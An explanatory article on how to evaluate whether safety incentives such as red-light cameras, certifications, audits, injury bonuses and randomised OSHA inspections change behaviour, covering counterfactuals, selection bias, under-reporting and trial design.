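# Evaluating Whether Safety Incentives Change the Behaviour They Target

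## What it means for a safety incentive to work

A safety incentive is a reward, penalty, inspection, certificate or piece of publicity meant to make people or firms act more safely. Governments use them on drivers and factories, insurers on policyholders, and companies on staff and suppliers. Evaluating an incentive means finding out whether people or firms act differently because of it, and by how much. The methods come mainly from statistics, economics and public health. The same question now applies to companies that build advanced AI systems, as they make public safety commitments and come under new laws.

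If a factory's injury rate falls in the year after an inspection, the inspection may have caused the fall, or the factory may have bought better machines for other reasons or had a lucky year. To know whether the inspection worked, the evaluator needs to know what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

### From incentive to behaviour to harm

To reduce harm, a safety incentive must first change the target behaviour, meaning the conduct its designers want to influence. That change must then reduce the harm they care about. An incentive can change the behaviour without reducing the harm.

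Red-light cameras are a well-documented safety incentive. They photograph cars that enter an intersection after the light has turned red, and the owner gets a fine. They reduce the behaviour they target. *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher, 2017) cites earlier work by Martinez and Porter, who watched drivers at eight city intersections and saw red-light running fall by 67% in the eight months after the cameras went in.

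Gallagher and Fisher tested the second link in Houston, Texas. The city began installing cameras in 2006 and eventually had them at 66 intersections. Voters narrowly banned them in November 2010, and the city switched them off immediately. Using 12 years of police accident records, Gallagher and Fisher compared the camera intersections with similar Houston intersections that had never had a camera, before and after the switch-off. After the switch-off, angle collisions (one car driving into the side of another) rose by 26%, and all other accidents fell by 18%. Morel's (2020) summary of the published version, *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras*, gives 19% instead of 18%. Angle collisions make up only about a third of accidents at a typical intersection, so the two changes roughly cancel. Total accidents fell by an estimated 3%, too small a change to distinguish from zero.

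When a light with a red-light camera turns yellow, some drivers brake who would otherwise have carried on, because running the red would bring a near-certain ticket. They accept a higher risk of being hit from behind. The safety benefit may be small, because most violations happen just after the light turns red, before the cross traffic has begun to move, and many of the violations a camera deters would have hurt nobody.

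Other researchers read the evidence on cameras differently. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of systematic reviews, describes one review by Aeron-Thomas and Hess that found fewer casualty crashes with cameras, and another by Erke that found about 10% fewer right-angle collisions but 40% more rear-end ones. The overview rates the quality of the first review as moderate and the second as critically low. Researchers still dispute the cameras' effect on total harm, but not their effect on red-light running. An evaluator who measured only red-light running in Houston would have wrongly called the cameras a success, while one who measured only total accidents might have wrongly concluded that drivers ignored them.

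Researchers also rarely see the target behaviour itself. They rely on an outcome measure, a recorded quantity that stands in for it, and the two can move in opposite directions. Tickets at Houston's camera intersections fell by 99.91% in the year after the cameras were switched off, because the cameras no longer issued them. Driving is very unlikely to have improved that much. Where Porter and colleagues watched drivers after a camera removal, red-light running returned to roughly its old level within a year.

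### Kinds of incentive

A payment rewards safe conduct directly, as when a car insurer gives a discount to a driver who lets it record her speed and braking. A fine, such as a red-light ticket, makes unsafe conduct expensive. An inspection raises the chance that somebody notices unsafe conduct. A restaurant cook who knows that a health officer can turn up unannounced keeps the raw chicken away from the salad. Publicity relies on customers, so a restaurant may have to hang its hygiene grade in the window. Liability works through the courts. A shopkeeper clears the ice from her steps partly because a customer who slips can sue her.

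A firm gets a certificate when an outside body confirms that it meets a standard, and can then show the certificate to buyers. A building contractor might get one to bid for a large client's work. Much of the research concerns OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing health and safety at work and the basis of the newer ISO 45001. OHSAS 18001 requires firms to put certain processes and procedures in place but not to have a low injury rate, so for the incentive to work, the written procedures must also change what people do on the shop floor.

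These instruments have different weak points (for instance, a bonus for a month without injuries also rewards workers who don't report an injury). But who decides which firms or places come under the incentive often matters more to an evaluator. Careful firms may be the first to apply for a voluntary certificate, and cities tend to put cameras at dangerous intersections. In both cases, the treated group (those exposed to the incentive) differed from everyone else before the incentive began.

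### The missing counterfactual

Statisticians express the problem in the notation of potential outcomes, which the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces to a 1923 paper by Jerzy Neyman. If Y is a firm's injuries per 100 workers in a given year, the firm has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the rate it would have with a certificate, and Y(0), the rate it would have without one. The effect of the certificate on that firm is Y(1) − Y(0). But the firm either holds the certificate that year or does not, so researchers see only one of the two rates, and the other is the counterfactual.

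Comparing the same firm before and after it signs up does not by itself solve this problem. The textbook gives the example of someone who takes an aspirin and whose headache then goes away. She seems to have observed both outcomes, but she has observed Y(0) for her earlier self and Y(1) for her later self, and the headache might have passed anyway. A before-and-after comparison gives the right answer only if the outcome would have stayed the same without the treatment, and no data can confirm that. The assumption is especially poor for a firm that signs up after an unusually bad year, since a more ordinary year tends to follow whatever the firm does.

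Since individual effects are out of reach, researchers aim for averages. Write Z = 1 for firms with the certificate and Z = 0 for firms without, and let E[...] stand for an average, with the group named after the bar. The average effect on the treated is then

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = 1] = E[Y(1) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 1].

The first term on the right is in the records: it is the average injury rate of the certified firms. The second is the rate that those same firms would have had without certification, and no record contains it. The obvious move is to put the uncertified firms' rate in its place and take the plain difference between the two groups. Adding and subtracting the missing term shows what that difference contains:

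E[Y(1) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0]
= (E[Y(1) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 1]) + (E[Y(0) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0]).

The first bracket is the average effect on the treated. The second is the selection bias, the difference the two groups would have shown even if no firm had been certified.

Some invented numbers make this concrete.

| Injuries per 100 workers | With certificate, Y(1) | Without certificate, Y(0) |
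|---|---|---|
| Certified firms | 4 (recorded) | 4.5 (never observed) |
| Uncertified firms | never observed | 6 (recorded) |

The naive gap between certified and uncertified firms is 4 − 6 = −2, or a third fewer injuries. Without certification, the certified firms would have had 4.5, so the effect of certification on them is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, a reduction of about 11%. The remaining 4.5 − 6 = −1.5, three quarters of the gap, is selection bias, which exists because safer firms sought the certificate.

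Whether that matters depends on the decision being made. A buyer who wants a safe supplier can use the gap of −2, because certified firms are safer and she does not need to know why. A regulator deciding whether to promote the certificate needs the effect on certified firms, −0.5. A regulator who wants to make certification compulsory needs the average effect on the untreated, because the firms that would have to join are the uncertified ones. That effect depends on the empty cell in the bottom row.

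The average effect on those who take part can have the opposite sign from the average effect on everyone. The textbook simulates 500 patients for whom a treatment lowers a health score by about half a point on average. A doctor who could foresee each patient's response and treated only those who would come to no harm would see treated patients score 2.17 points above the untreated. The distributions behind the simulation imply that the treated patients gain about 0.64 points on average from the treatment, and most of the rest of the gap is selection bias. A second doctor, who can't foresee any patient's response and tosses a coin for each one, gets a gap of −0.55 points, close to the average effect on all patients.

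Selection bias can also make an incentive look worse than it is. The Baker Institute's *Report on the Effects of Houston-area Red Light Monitoring Cameras* points out that if high-risk approaches to an intersection get cameras and low-risk ones do not, a comparison between the two also reflects their difference in risk. The cameras could then appear to increase crashes even if they prevented many.

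Research on OHSAS 18001 shows how hard the two parts are to separate in practice. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for US workplaces and found both parts. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, and certification then cut their cases by an estimated 20%. In *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024) found only the first part in Denmark. They compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not. The adopters' risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after.

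The Danish result appears to mean that the certificate achieved nothing, but Dyreborg and colleagues caution that adopters may have improved their safety while preparing for the audit. If so, part of the early 14% is an effect of the incentive, and its measured effect depends on whether treatment starts when the firm is certified or when it decides to seek certification. The data are not enough to tell which reading is right.

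### One firm's treatment and another's outcome

Writing a firm's potential outcomes as Y(1) and Y(0) assumes that they do not depend on which other firms are treated. This assumption is called *no interference*. Flu vaccination violates it, because a person whose friends are vaccinated is less likely to catch flu even if she is unvaccinated. Road cameras may violate it too. If drivers change their routes to avoid the cameras, the comparison intersections no longer show what would have happened without the programme.

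A companion assumption, consistency, is that the treatment has only one version. If one auditor spends a week in the plant and another approves the paperwork from his desk, "certified" covers two different treatments, and Y(1) has no single meaning. *A First Course in Causal Inference* follows the statistician Donald Rubin in calling the two assumptions together the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA.

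### Chance, confidence intervals and p-values

Even a comparison free of selection bias will miss the true effect by some amount, called sampling error, because it covers a limited number of firms and accidents are partly luck. Researchers usually express this error with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of cases if used repeatedly in valid studies. For the Danish 14% reduction in risk, the interval runs from 2% to 24%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines a p-value as the probability of a result at least as far from the model's prediction as the observed one, if every assumption in the model were correct. Those assumptions usually include that the effect is zero. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05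 or less. The p-value is not the probability that the incentive had no effect, though people with statistical training often read it that way. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including methodology instructors.

An insignificant result, such as Houston's 3%, does not prove that the effect is zero, and the wider the confidence interval, the larger the effect that remains plausible. A narrow interval does not protect against selection bias. In the invented example, records from a hundred thousand firms would give a very precise estimate of the naive gap, −2, but the true effect would still be −0.5.

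### What stands in for the counterfactual

Every design for estimating the average effect on the treated needs a substitute for E[Y(0) | Z = 1]. In a randomised trial, the researcher creates the substitute by assigning the incentive at random. The other designs below are quasi-experiments, in which somebody else decided who was treated and the researcher must find a substitute in the data.

- Randomised trial: the average outcome of the units that the lottery left without the incentive.
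- Matching: the outcomes of untreated units whose recorded characteristics were similar beforehand.
- Difference-in-differences: the treated group's own earlier level, plus the change in a comparison group over the same period.
- Comparison at a cut-off: the outcomes of units that fell just on the other side of the threshold for the incentive, such as firms one worker too small for a rule to apply.
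- Comparison at the date of a change: the treated group's earlier trend, which the researcher extends past the day the incentive began.
- Synthetic control: a weighted average of untreated units, with weights that make it follow the treated unit's past as closely as possible.

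## Measuring the behaviour rather than the report of it

All of these designs estimate what the outcome measure would have been without the incentive. But an incentive can also change how well the outcome measure tracks the target behaviour, especially when somebody's bonus or penalty depends on a figure that they report themselves. Write the injuries that a factory reports in a year as

R = N × r,

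where N is the true number of injuries and r is the share that reaches the records. Suppose the factory has 100 injuries and records 80% of them, so its log shows 80. Management then offers a bonus for a low count. The factory still has 100 injuries, but now it records only 60% of them, and the log shows 60. That looks like a 25% improvement, and nobody is any safer.

A perfect comparison group does not solve this. If a lottery decided which of a thousand identical factories paid the bonus, the evaluator would get a sound estimate of

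R(1) − R(0) = N(1)r(1) − N(0)r(0) = 60 − 80 = −20.

Assigning the bonus by lottery lets us conclude that it caused the fall in recorded injuries, but not how much of the fall came from fewer injuries and how much from a smaller share being reported. The same problem arises when hospitals code their own diagnoses or AI developers publish their own safety test results.

Under-reporting does less damage if the incentive doesn't change it. If a factory always hides 40% of its injuries, the estimated percentage effect is still right, because r cancels out of R(1)/R(0), although the estimated number of injuries prevented is too low. The greater problem is that the incentive can change r, in either direction. US safety inspectors review a workplace's injury records when they visit, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a US Government Accountability Office report. If an inspection cuts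 injuries from 100 to 80 but raises recording from 60% to 80%, recorded injuries rise from 60 to 64, and the inspection looks harmful even though it prevented 20 injuries.

### Who pays the auditor

Something similar happened in the Indian state of Gujarat, and researchers could see it because they measured pollution themselves. Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who was supposed to take air and water samples in three seasons. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a full set of samples at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

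In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for some factories. They randomly assigned plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to treatment or comparison groups. After removing ineligible plants, they had 233 treated and 240 comparison plants. At the treated plants, the researchers chose the auditor by lottery, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Technicians from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spot in the plant. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the technicians' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

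Near the end of the second year, the technicians also re-measured pollution at a sample of comparison plants. The auditors there did not know this could happen, and the results did not affect their pay. At these plants, auditors placed 73% of their readings for airborne particles just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it. The technicians found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit, where the auditors had put 7%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Firms that audited plants in both groups at the same time reported more violations where the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the result.

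A survey about six months after the last audits found that emissions at treated plants were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at comparison plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the worst polluters. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for plants far above the limit, which may explain why the worst polluters reduced their emissions most.

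An evaluator who had only the audit reports would have got the sign wrong:

| Treated plants minus comparison plants | Auditors' reports, years 1 and 2 | Independent survey afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Average pollution, in standard deviations | +0.10 | −0.21 |
| Readings within the legal limit, in percentage points | −15 | +3 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The evidence on emissions is weaker than the evidence on reporting. A few very dirty comparison plants account for much of the gap, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11, at the edge of statistical significance. Duflo and colleagues argue for keeping those readings, because other samples from the same plants were also far above average. The result also depended on surveying plants with no audit on file, which were roughly three in ten in a given year. Among plants that did submit an audit, the fall in emissions was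 smaller and not significant, apparently because the dirtiest comparison plants had not submitted one.

The trial tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show which part caused the effect. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay contributed, but this comparison is over time, not randomised.

### How many workplace injuries go unrecorded

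An injury at work in the United States reaches the official statistics only if the worker tells the employer and the employer records it. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 US studies of reporting by workers and found that between 20% and 91% did not report their injuries or illnesses. The range is wide partly because the studies asked about different things. The 20% figure covers any work injury that apprentice carpenters had ever had, while the 91% figure is for nursing-home workers with recent low back pain, most of whom had not filed a compensation claim. Workers who did not report mentioned fear, the effort of reporting and the belief that the injury was minor or part of the job.

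Researchers estimate how many injuries are missing from official records by comparing two lists, a method called capture–recapture. One list is the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, which draws on employers' logs, and the other is the file of workers' compensation claims. Suppose the survey lists 600 injuries, the claims file lists 500, and 300 appear on both. The survey then includes 300 of the 500 claims, or 60%. If it includes the same share of all injuries, the true total is 600 / 0.6 = 1,000. This assumes that being on one list does not make an injury more likely to be on the other. It probably does, since a worker who files a claim has usually told her employer, and the estimate is then too low. Clerical errors raise the estimate, because an injury that researchers fail to match across the lists counts as missing from one of them.

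Boden and Ozonoff (2008) cite a Michigan study of this kind, which estimated that the survey captured only 32% of injuries and illnesses and compensation records captured 66%. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments Made* gives totals from a study that linked the records of six states. Almost 340,000 injuries that led to lost working time were missing from the survey, more than 180,000 from the compensation records, and about 69,000 from both. The Bureau's own review, *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data*, reports, however, that estimates vary widely with the method and the state, and that some research finds only a small undercount.

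For an evaluator, it matters more whether the gap between actual and reported injuries differs between the groups she compares. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* estimates that 33% of injuries to teaching staff in precarious jobs went unreported in 2013, against 22% for those in secure jobs (the 33% is rough, based on 131 recorded cases). The pattern was similar in several other occupations. So a firm that responds to a safety rule by giving dangerous work to temporary staff could lower its recorded injuries without preventing any.

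### Bonuses for injury-free periods

GAO estimated from a survey that 22% of US manufacturers rewarded workers for having few or no reported injuries in 2010, while 14% rewarded conduct such as pointing out hazards. The BP refinery in Texas City tied bonuses to low injury rates before an explosion in March 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180. An independent panel later found that workers there had been afraid to report risky conditions. A single case is not enough to tell whether the bonuses discouraged them from reporting.

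Group bonuses add pressure from colleagues. The review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* describes a scheme in which each group of company drivers started the year with 200 Swedish kronor per vehicle and lost 100 or 200 for every accident one of them caused. Whatever was left paid for a party or a trip. This gives colleagues a reason to tell each other to slow down. It also gives drivers a reason not to report minor damage, such as a scraped bumper, because the report would reduce the whole group's money.

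Many experts believe that such schemes suppress reporting, but researchers have hardly tested this. GAO found six studies of safety incentive schemes from 2001 to 2011, and only two looked at reporting. Neither found a link, though one relied on nurses' estimates of how often people in their workplace reported injuries, which they may not have known. Three other studies found that recorded injuries fell but did not measure the effect on reporting, so there may have been fewer injuries or workers may have reported a smaller share of them. In the carpenter study that Kyung and colleagues review, apprentices were more likely to report their injuries if their employers rewarded injury-free work, and less likely if their employers disciplined injured workers. Employers who pay such rewards may also be more careful in other ways, which would again be selection bias. The suspicion that these bonuses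 suppress reporting is reasonable but unproven. Until researchers test it properly, an injury log is weak evidence of whether a bonus based on that log reduces injuries.

### Bonus points for secure code

In software, a program can measure the outcome, so the measure doesn't depend on people reporting their own mistakes. Static scanners read source code and flag patterns that often go with security flaws. In *Security Incentivization*, Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding better scan results leads to more secure code. They studied 84 students in 14 teams at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. Each team built a multiplayer Android game with a phone app and a server. Eight teams could earn bonus points by reducing the number of issues that three such scanners flagged per line of code. The other six could earn as many points for good results from a scanner that checks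 general code quality. The points could raise a student's mark by a full grade.

The teams with the security bonus had a median of 5 flagged issues per 100 lines, compared with 8 for the comparison teams. The regression coefficient on the bonus was −0.396 (p = 0.034). Converted back from the model's scale, this is an average of 6.8 issues per 100 lines instead of 9.8, or about 30% fewer.

Rass and colleagues call this a controlled experiment, but they did not assign teams at random. Students picked one of four course sections to suit their timetables, before they knew about any bonus. The researchers then gave the security bonus to two whole sections and compared them with the other two, dividing the sections so that one particular instructor taught in both groups and the groups were similar in size. Students therefore could not choose their bonus, but each group had only two sections, and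 the other three instructors each taught in only one group. The published regressions do not account for teams in the same section sharing an instructor and a timetable, so the uncertainty is probably larger than p = 0.034 suggests. When the researchers separated apps from servers and the three phases of the course from each other, the difference between the groups was no longer significant (p = 0.28), though with 14 teams that model could easily miss a real effect.

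The security-bonus teams were also ahead before anyone could earn a bonus. Neither group could earn points in the first phase, which served as the baseline. The paper's regression coefficients imply the following averages:

| Flagged issues per 100 lines | End of phase 1, before any bonus | End of phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, comparison teams | 10.5 | 5.6 |
| Servers, security-bonus teams | 2.6 | 1.0 |
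| Apps, comparison teams | 21.7 | 11.3 |
| Apps, security-bonus teams | 10.2 | 8.7 |

The security-bonus teams' lead grew slightly on the servers, from 75% fewer issues per line to 82% fewer, but shrank on the apps, from 53% to 23%. Students knew from the start that a bonus was coming, so some may have coded carefully early on. But the formula gave points for improvement between phases, so a clean start was a poor way to earn them, though the students had not seen the exact formula. The points depended on the ratio of each phase's issue density to that of the phase before, and the groups did not differ significantly on this ratio. The paper interprets the security-bonus teams' higher average ratio on servers, 4.9 against 2.7, as a sign of greater effort, but by the paper's own definition a ratio above 1 means that issue density went up.

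Even if the bonus did lower the count, the games may have been no harder to attack. The researchers judged success with the same three scanners that determined the reward, and a team can reduce warnings by rewriting harmless code while leaving a serious flaw that the scanners miss. It can also write more lines, which lowers the number of issues per line. The security-bonus teams' apps were much longer, at roughly 5,800 lines against 3,200, although those teams also had more members. One of the three scanners, Detekt, checks general code quality, so some of the "security issues" had little to do with security. Rass and colleagues acknowledge that scanner findings are not the same as exploitable flaws and that they did no penetration testing, in which somebody tries to break in. Having an outsider attack all 14 finished games would have measured an outcome that neither group had been rewarded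 for.

### Better outcome measures

The most direct remedy is an independent second measurement, which estimates r instead of assuming it. If a check finds that the treated factories' logs contain 60% of their injuries and the comparison factories' logs contain 80%, the corrected figures are 60 / 0.6 and 80 / 0.8, which both equal 100, and the apparent improvement disappears. Checking a random sample is enough, which keeps the cost down. The check must include the comparison group to estimate what r would have been without the incentive. The checkers must also have nothing to gain from the result, and that may not last. Duflo and colleagues warn that, over more than two years, the technicians might have started to collude with the auditors.

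A cheaper option is to measure injuries that are hard to hide. Workers can hide a sore wrist more easily than a broken leg. Boden, Nestoriak and Pierce (2010), in *Using Capture-Recapture Analysis to Identify Factors Associated with Differential Reporting*, found in Wisconsin records that the official survey captured a larger share of acute injuries such as fractures. *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia* reports a similar pattern in Australian figures, with about 36% of workers injured in 2010 receiving compensation, compared with 80% of those whose injury kept them off work for more than a week. Severe injuries can also help show whether workers are still reporting minor ones. If recorded sprains fall by 25% after a bonus begins and fractures do not fall, workers have quite possibly stopped reporting sprains, although the bonus may instead have prevented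 sprains but not fractures. Severe injuries are rare, however, so the confidence intervals are wide.

Evaluators can also observe the behaviour directly, as Porter and colleagues did with red-light running. *Evaluating the effects of safety incentives on worker safety behavior control* uses software to classify what workers are doing in images. The result does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, though people may behave better when they know a camera is on them.

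Every measure has some weakness, so it helps to use several that fail for different reasons. Three scanners that read the same code may well miss the same flaws, but an injury log, hospital admissions and on-site observation have much less in common. A worker who hides a sprain from her foreman to protect the bonus has no reason to avoid the hospital when she breaks a leg, and an observer can still see that a machine is missing its guard.

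## Randomised trials

Even a perfectly measured outcome leaves the counterfactual missing. A randomised trial supplies it by letting chance decide who comes under the incentive. The selection bias is

E[Y(0) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0],

and it arises when a firm's Z depends on its Y(0), as it does when safer firms volunteer. A lottery breaks that link. If an agency draws firms from a hat, the firms it draws and the firms it leaves behind are both random samples from the same list. Each group's expected average is then the average of the whole list, E[Y(0)], so the two terms are equal and the bias is zero in expectation.

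"In expectation" means averaged over all the draws that could have happened. For example, an evaluator might draw two factories at random for inspection from four that would have 2, 4, 6 and 8 injuries next year if nobody inspected them.

| Factories drawn | Their average without inspection | Average of the other two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| 2 and 6 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
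| 2 and 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 and 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 and 8 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 6 and 8 | 7 | 3 | +4 |

The six draws are equally likely, and the differences average zero. If the two safest factories volunteered instead, the difference would be −4 every time. A single draw can still be off by 4, but this sampling error, unlike selection bias, shrinks as the groups grow (quadrupling the number of factories halves it). A lottery also balances traits that nobody has recorded, such as how much a manager cares about safety.

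### Being chosen and being inspected

Inspectors do not reach every factory assigned to them by lottery, and they visit some in the comparison group, perhaps after a complaint. Evaluators call these comparison-group visits crossovers. Comparing visited factories with unvisited ones brings back selection bias. An inspector may have skipped a factory because it was about to close, or visited one because a worker had just lost a finger.

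The safe comparison keeps every factory in the group that the lottery gave it. The difference between the groups is the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being chosen. It answers the question of an agency that wants to know what its programme achieves, missed visits included. A factory owner would rather know what a visit does, which is the treatment-on-the-treated effect:

effect of inspection = effect of being chosen / (share inspected among the chosen − share inspected among the rest).

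Suppose a lottery chooses factories for inspection, and inspectors visit 80% of the chosen factories and 20% of the others. The chosen factories average 4.7 injuries per 100 workers and the others average 5.0, so the effect of being chosen is −0.3. In both groups, about 20% of factories would have been inspected regardless of the lottery, and another 20% would not have been inspected either way. The lottery determined inspection only for the remaining 60%, so they must account for the whole difference. The effect of inspection on them is −0.3 / 0.6 = −0.5 injuries per 100 workers.

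This calculation assumes that being chosen affects injuries only through the inspection, and that no factory would be inspected if it were not chosen but left uninspected if it were. When there are crossovers, the result applies only to factories whose inspection depended on the draw, not to those that an inspector would have visited anyway. The division enlarges the sampling error along with the estimate, so the estimated effect of inspection is larger than the effect of being chosen but no more certain.

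### Lost data, shared workplaces and plans made in advance

A lottery balances the groups on the day of the draw, but they may become unbalanced if some units later drop out of the data, which is called attrition. If inspections drove the most dangerous factories out of business, for example, the surviving inspected factories would look safer than the uninspected ones even if none of them had changed anything.

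Missing data badly weakened a trial for the US Department of Labor. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran a programme called Site-Specific Targeting that sent inspectors to workplaces with high injury rates. *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) reports on 2,520 such workplaces. One part of the trial tested a warning letter together with an inspection. OSHA inspected 73.3% of the 840 workplaces assigned to this treatment and 6.8% of the 425 in the comparison group, so random assignment made a large difference to which workplaces were inspected. But later injury rates were available for only 572 of these 1,265 workplaces. Peto and colleagues gave extra weight to workplaces that resembled the missing ones, which helps only if the two groups were also alike in unrecorded ways.

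The treated workplaces had 0.47 fewer injuries per 100 workers, or 7% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% fewer to 10% more. The trial therefore can't show whether the programme reduced injuries, and Peto and colleagues say that they could neither confirm nor refute earlier findings. A further problem with the test of the letter alone was that OSHA's website listed the comparison workplaces as having received the letter too, although OSHA said it had not sent them one.

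Sometimes an evaluator has to assign whole groups, or clusters. A safety bonus for half the workers on a production line would soon be known to the other half, so it makes more sense to draw lots between factories. But workers in one factory share a foreman and the same machines, and their accidents tend to rise and fall together. If each factory has m workers and the correlation between two workers in the same factory is ρ, the variance of the estimate is larger by a factor of

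1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 200 workers per factory and a correlation of only 0.05 between workers in the same factory, randomising by factory increases the variance of the estimated effect by a factor of about 11. Ten factories with a total of 2,000 workers therefore provide about as much information as 180 unrelated workers. The course sections in the secure-coding study were clusters of this kind.

The last danger is that researchers test many outcomes and find a significant effect by chance. If an incentive has no effect and they test 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Researchers can guard against this by pre-registering the trial, which means publishing their main outcomes and planned calculations before they see the results. Peto and colleagues named two main outcomes in advance, the injury rate and the chance of a later safety violation,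 and found no significant effect on either. In the most dangerous workplaces, they found significant effects on a few outcomes they had not named, but they warn readers not to draw conclusions from these.

### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 others that were eligible but not chosen. According to Levine's (2012) testimony to Congress under the same title, each comparison workplace was in the same industry and region as its inspected partner. Where several qualified, the researchers took the one with the most similar number of employees.

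The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because an inspection can lead an employer to record injuries more fully in its log but does not change the incentive to file or record a claim.

Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and their cost fell by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals, converted from the study's logarithmic scale, are about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for cost. The reduction seemed to last at least five years.

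Critics of OSHA argue that its inspections destroy jobs. Levine and colleagues found no sign of this, although some of their estimates are much more precise than others:

| Effect of inspection on | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The data make large job losses unlikely but are compatible with an 8% fall in sales. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the comparison firms had disappeared, a difference that chance could easily produce.

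Levine told Congress that the study of Cal/OSHA inspections was a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" of evaluation, but CLEAR, the Labor Department's research clearinghouse, classes it as non-experimental. Cal/OSHA did choose workplaces at random, but the researchers did not know which workplaces it had chosen from, so they had to build a comparison group from all the uninspected firms in the state. Inspectors had some discretion, so some of those firms may have been chosen and then skipped. CLEAR rates the evidence as moderate, noting that the two groups had similar injury levels and trends before the inspections.

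CLEAR's classification seems right, because a lottery removes selection bias only between the units it drew and those it could have drawn. Still, the random choice did remove the worst problem, which is that inspectors often go where an accident has just happened and a more ordinary year is likely to follow anyway.

### The national lottery

The same three researchers studied OSHA's national inspection programme using its lists of workplaces from 2001 to 2010. Each year, OSHA ranked workplaces by their reported injury rates and sent each local office the names of those with the highest rates in its area. An office that could not inspect them all entered the number it could manage, and OSHA's software picked that many at random. The researchers excluded an office's data for any year in which OSHA had assigned nearly all or nearly none of its listed workplaces, since there had been no real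 lottery. The study was cheap because both the lottery and the injury records already existed. The project summary, *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, gives its cost as about $153,000.

According to Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helped fund the study, being chosen for inspection reduced injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by 3% over the inspection year and the next three years. This result comes from the researchers' pre-specified analysis of 13,251 workplaces. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, so the effect of an inspection was about 4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries. Arnold Ventures calls this result (p = 0.07) "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

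The published article reports an effect more than twice as large. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 injuries. Yet the online appendix by Johnson and colleagues shows that the effect of being chosen had hardly moved:

| | Pre-specified result | Published article |
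|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Inspection year and next three | Lottery year and next four |
| Effect of being chosen | −3% (p = 0.07) | −3.4% (p ≈ 0.04) |
| Adjusts for comparison workplaces that OSHA inspected | No | Yes |
| Effect of an inspection | −4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries | −9%, or 2.4 fewer injuries |

Most of the difference comes from the crossovers. A workplace that was not chosen one year could be chosen the next, and by the end of the fourth year after the lottery, OSHA had inspected 28% of the comparison workplaces and 78% of the chosen ones. The 4% figure is calculated as if OSHA had inspected none of the comparison workplaces, and Arnold Ventures itself calls the figure conservative for this reason. Dividing 3.4% by the actual gap of 50 percentage points gives about 7%.

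Timing can account for the rest. By the end of the lottery year, OSHA had visited only 18% of the chosen workplaces, so that year's injuries are weak evidence of what inspections do. If an inspection starts to prevent injuries only in the following calendar year, the average gap in exposure over the five years is 40 points rather than 50, and the same 3.4% becomes 8.7%. The published figure may rest on a somewhat different assumption, but a reasonable guess about timing can change the estimate this much.

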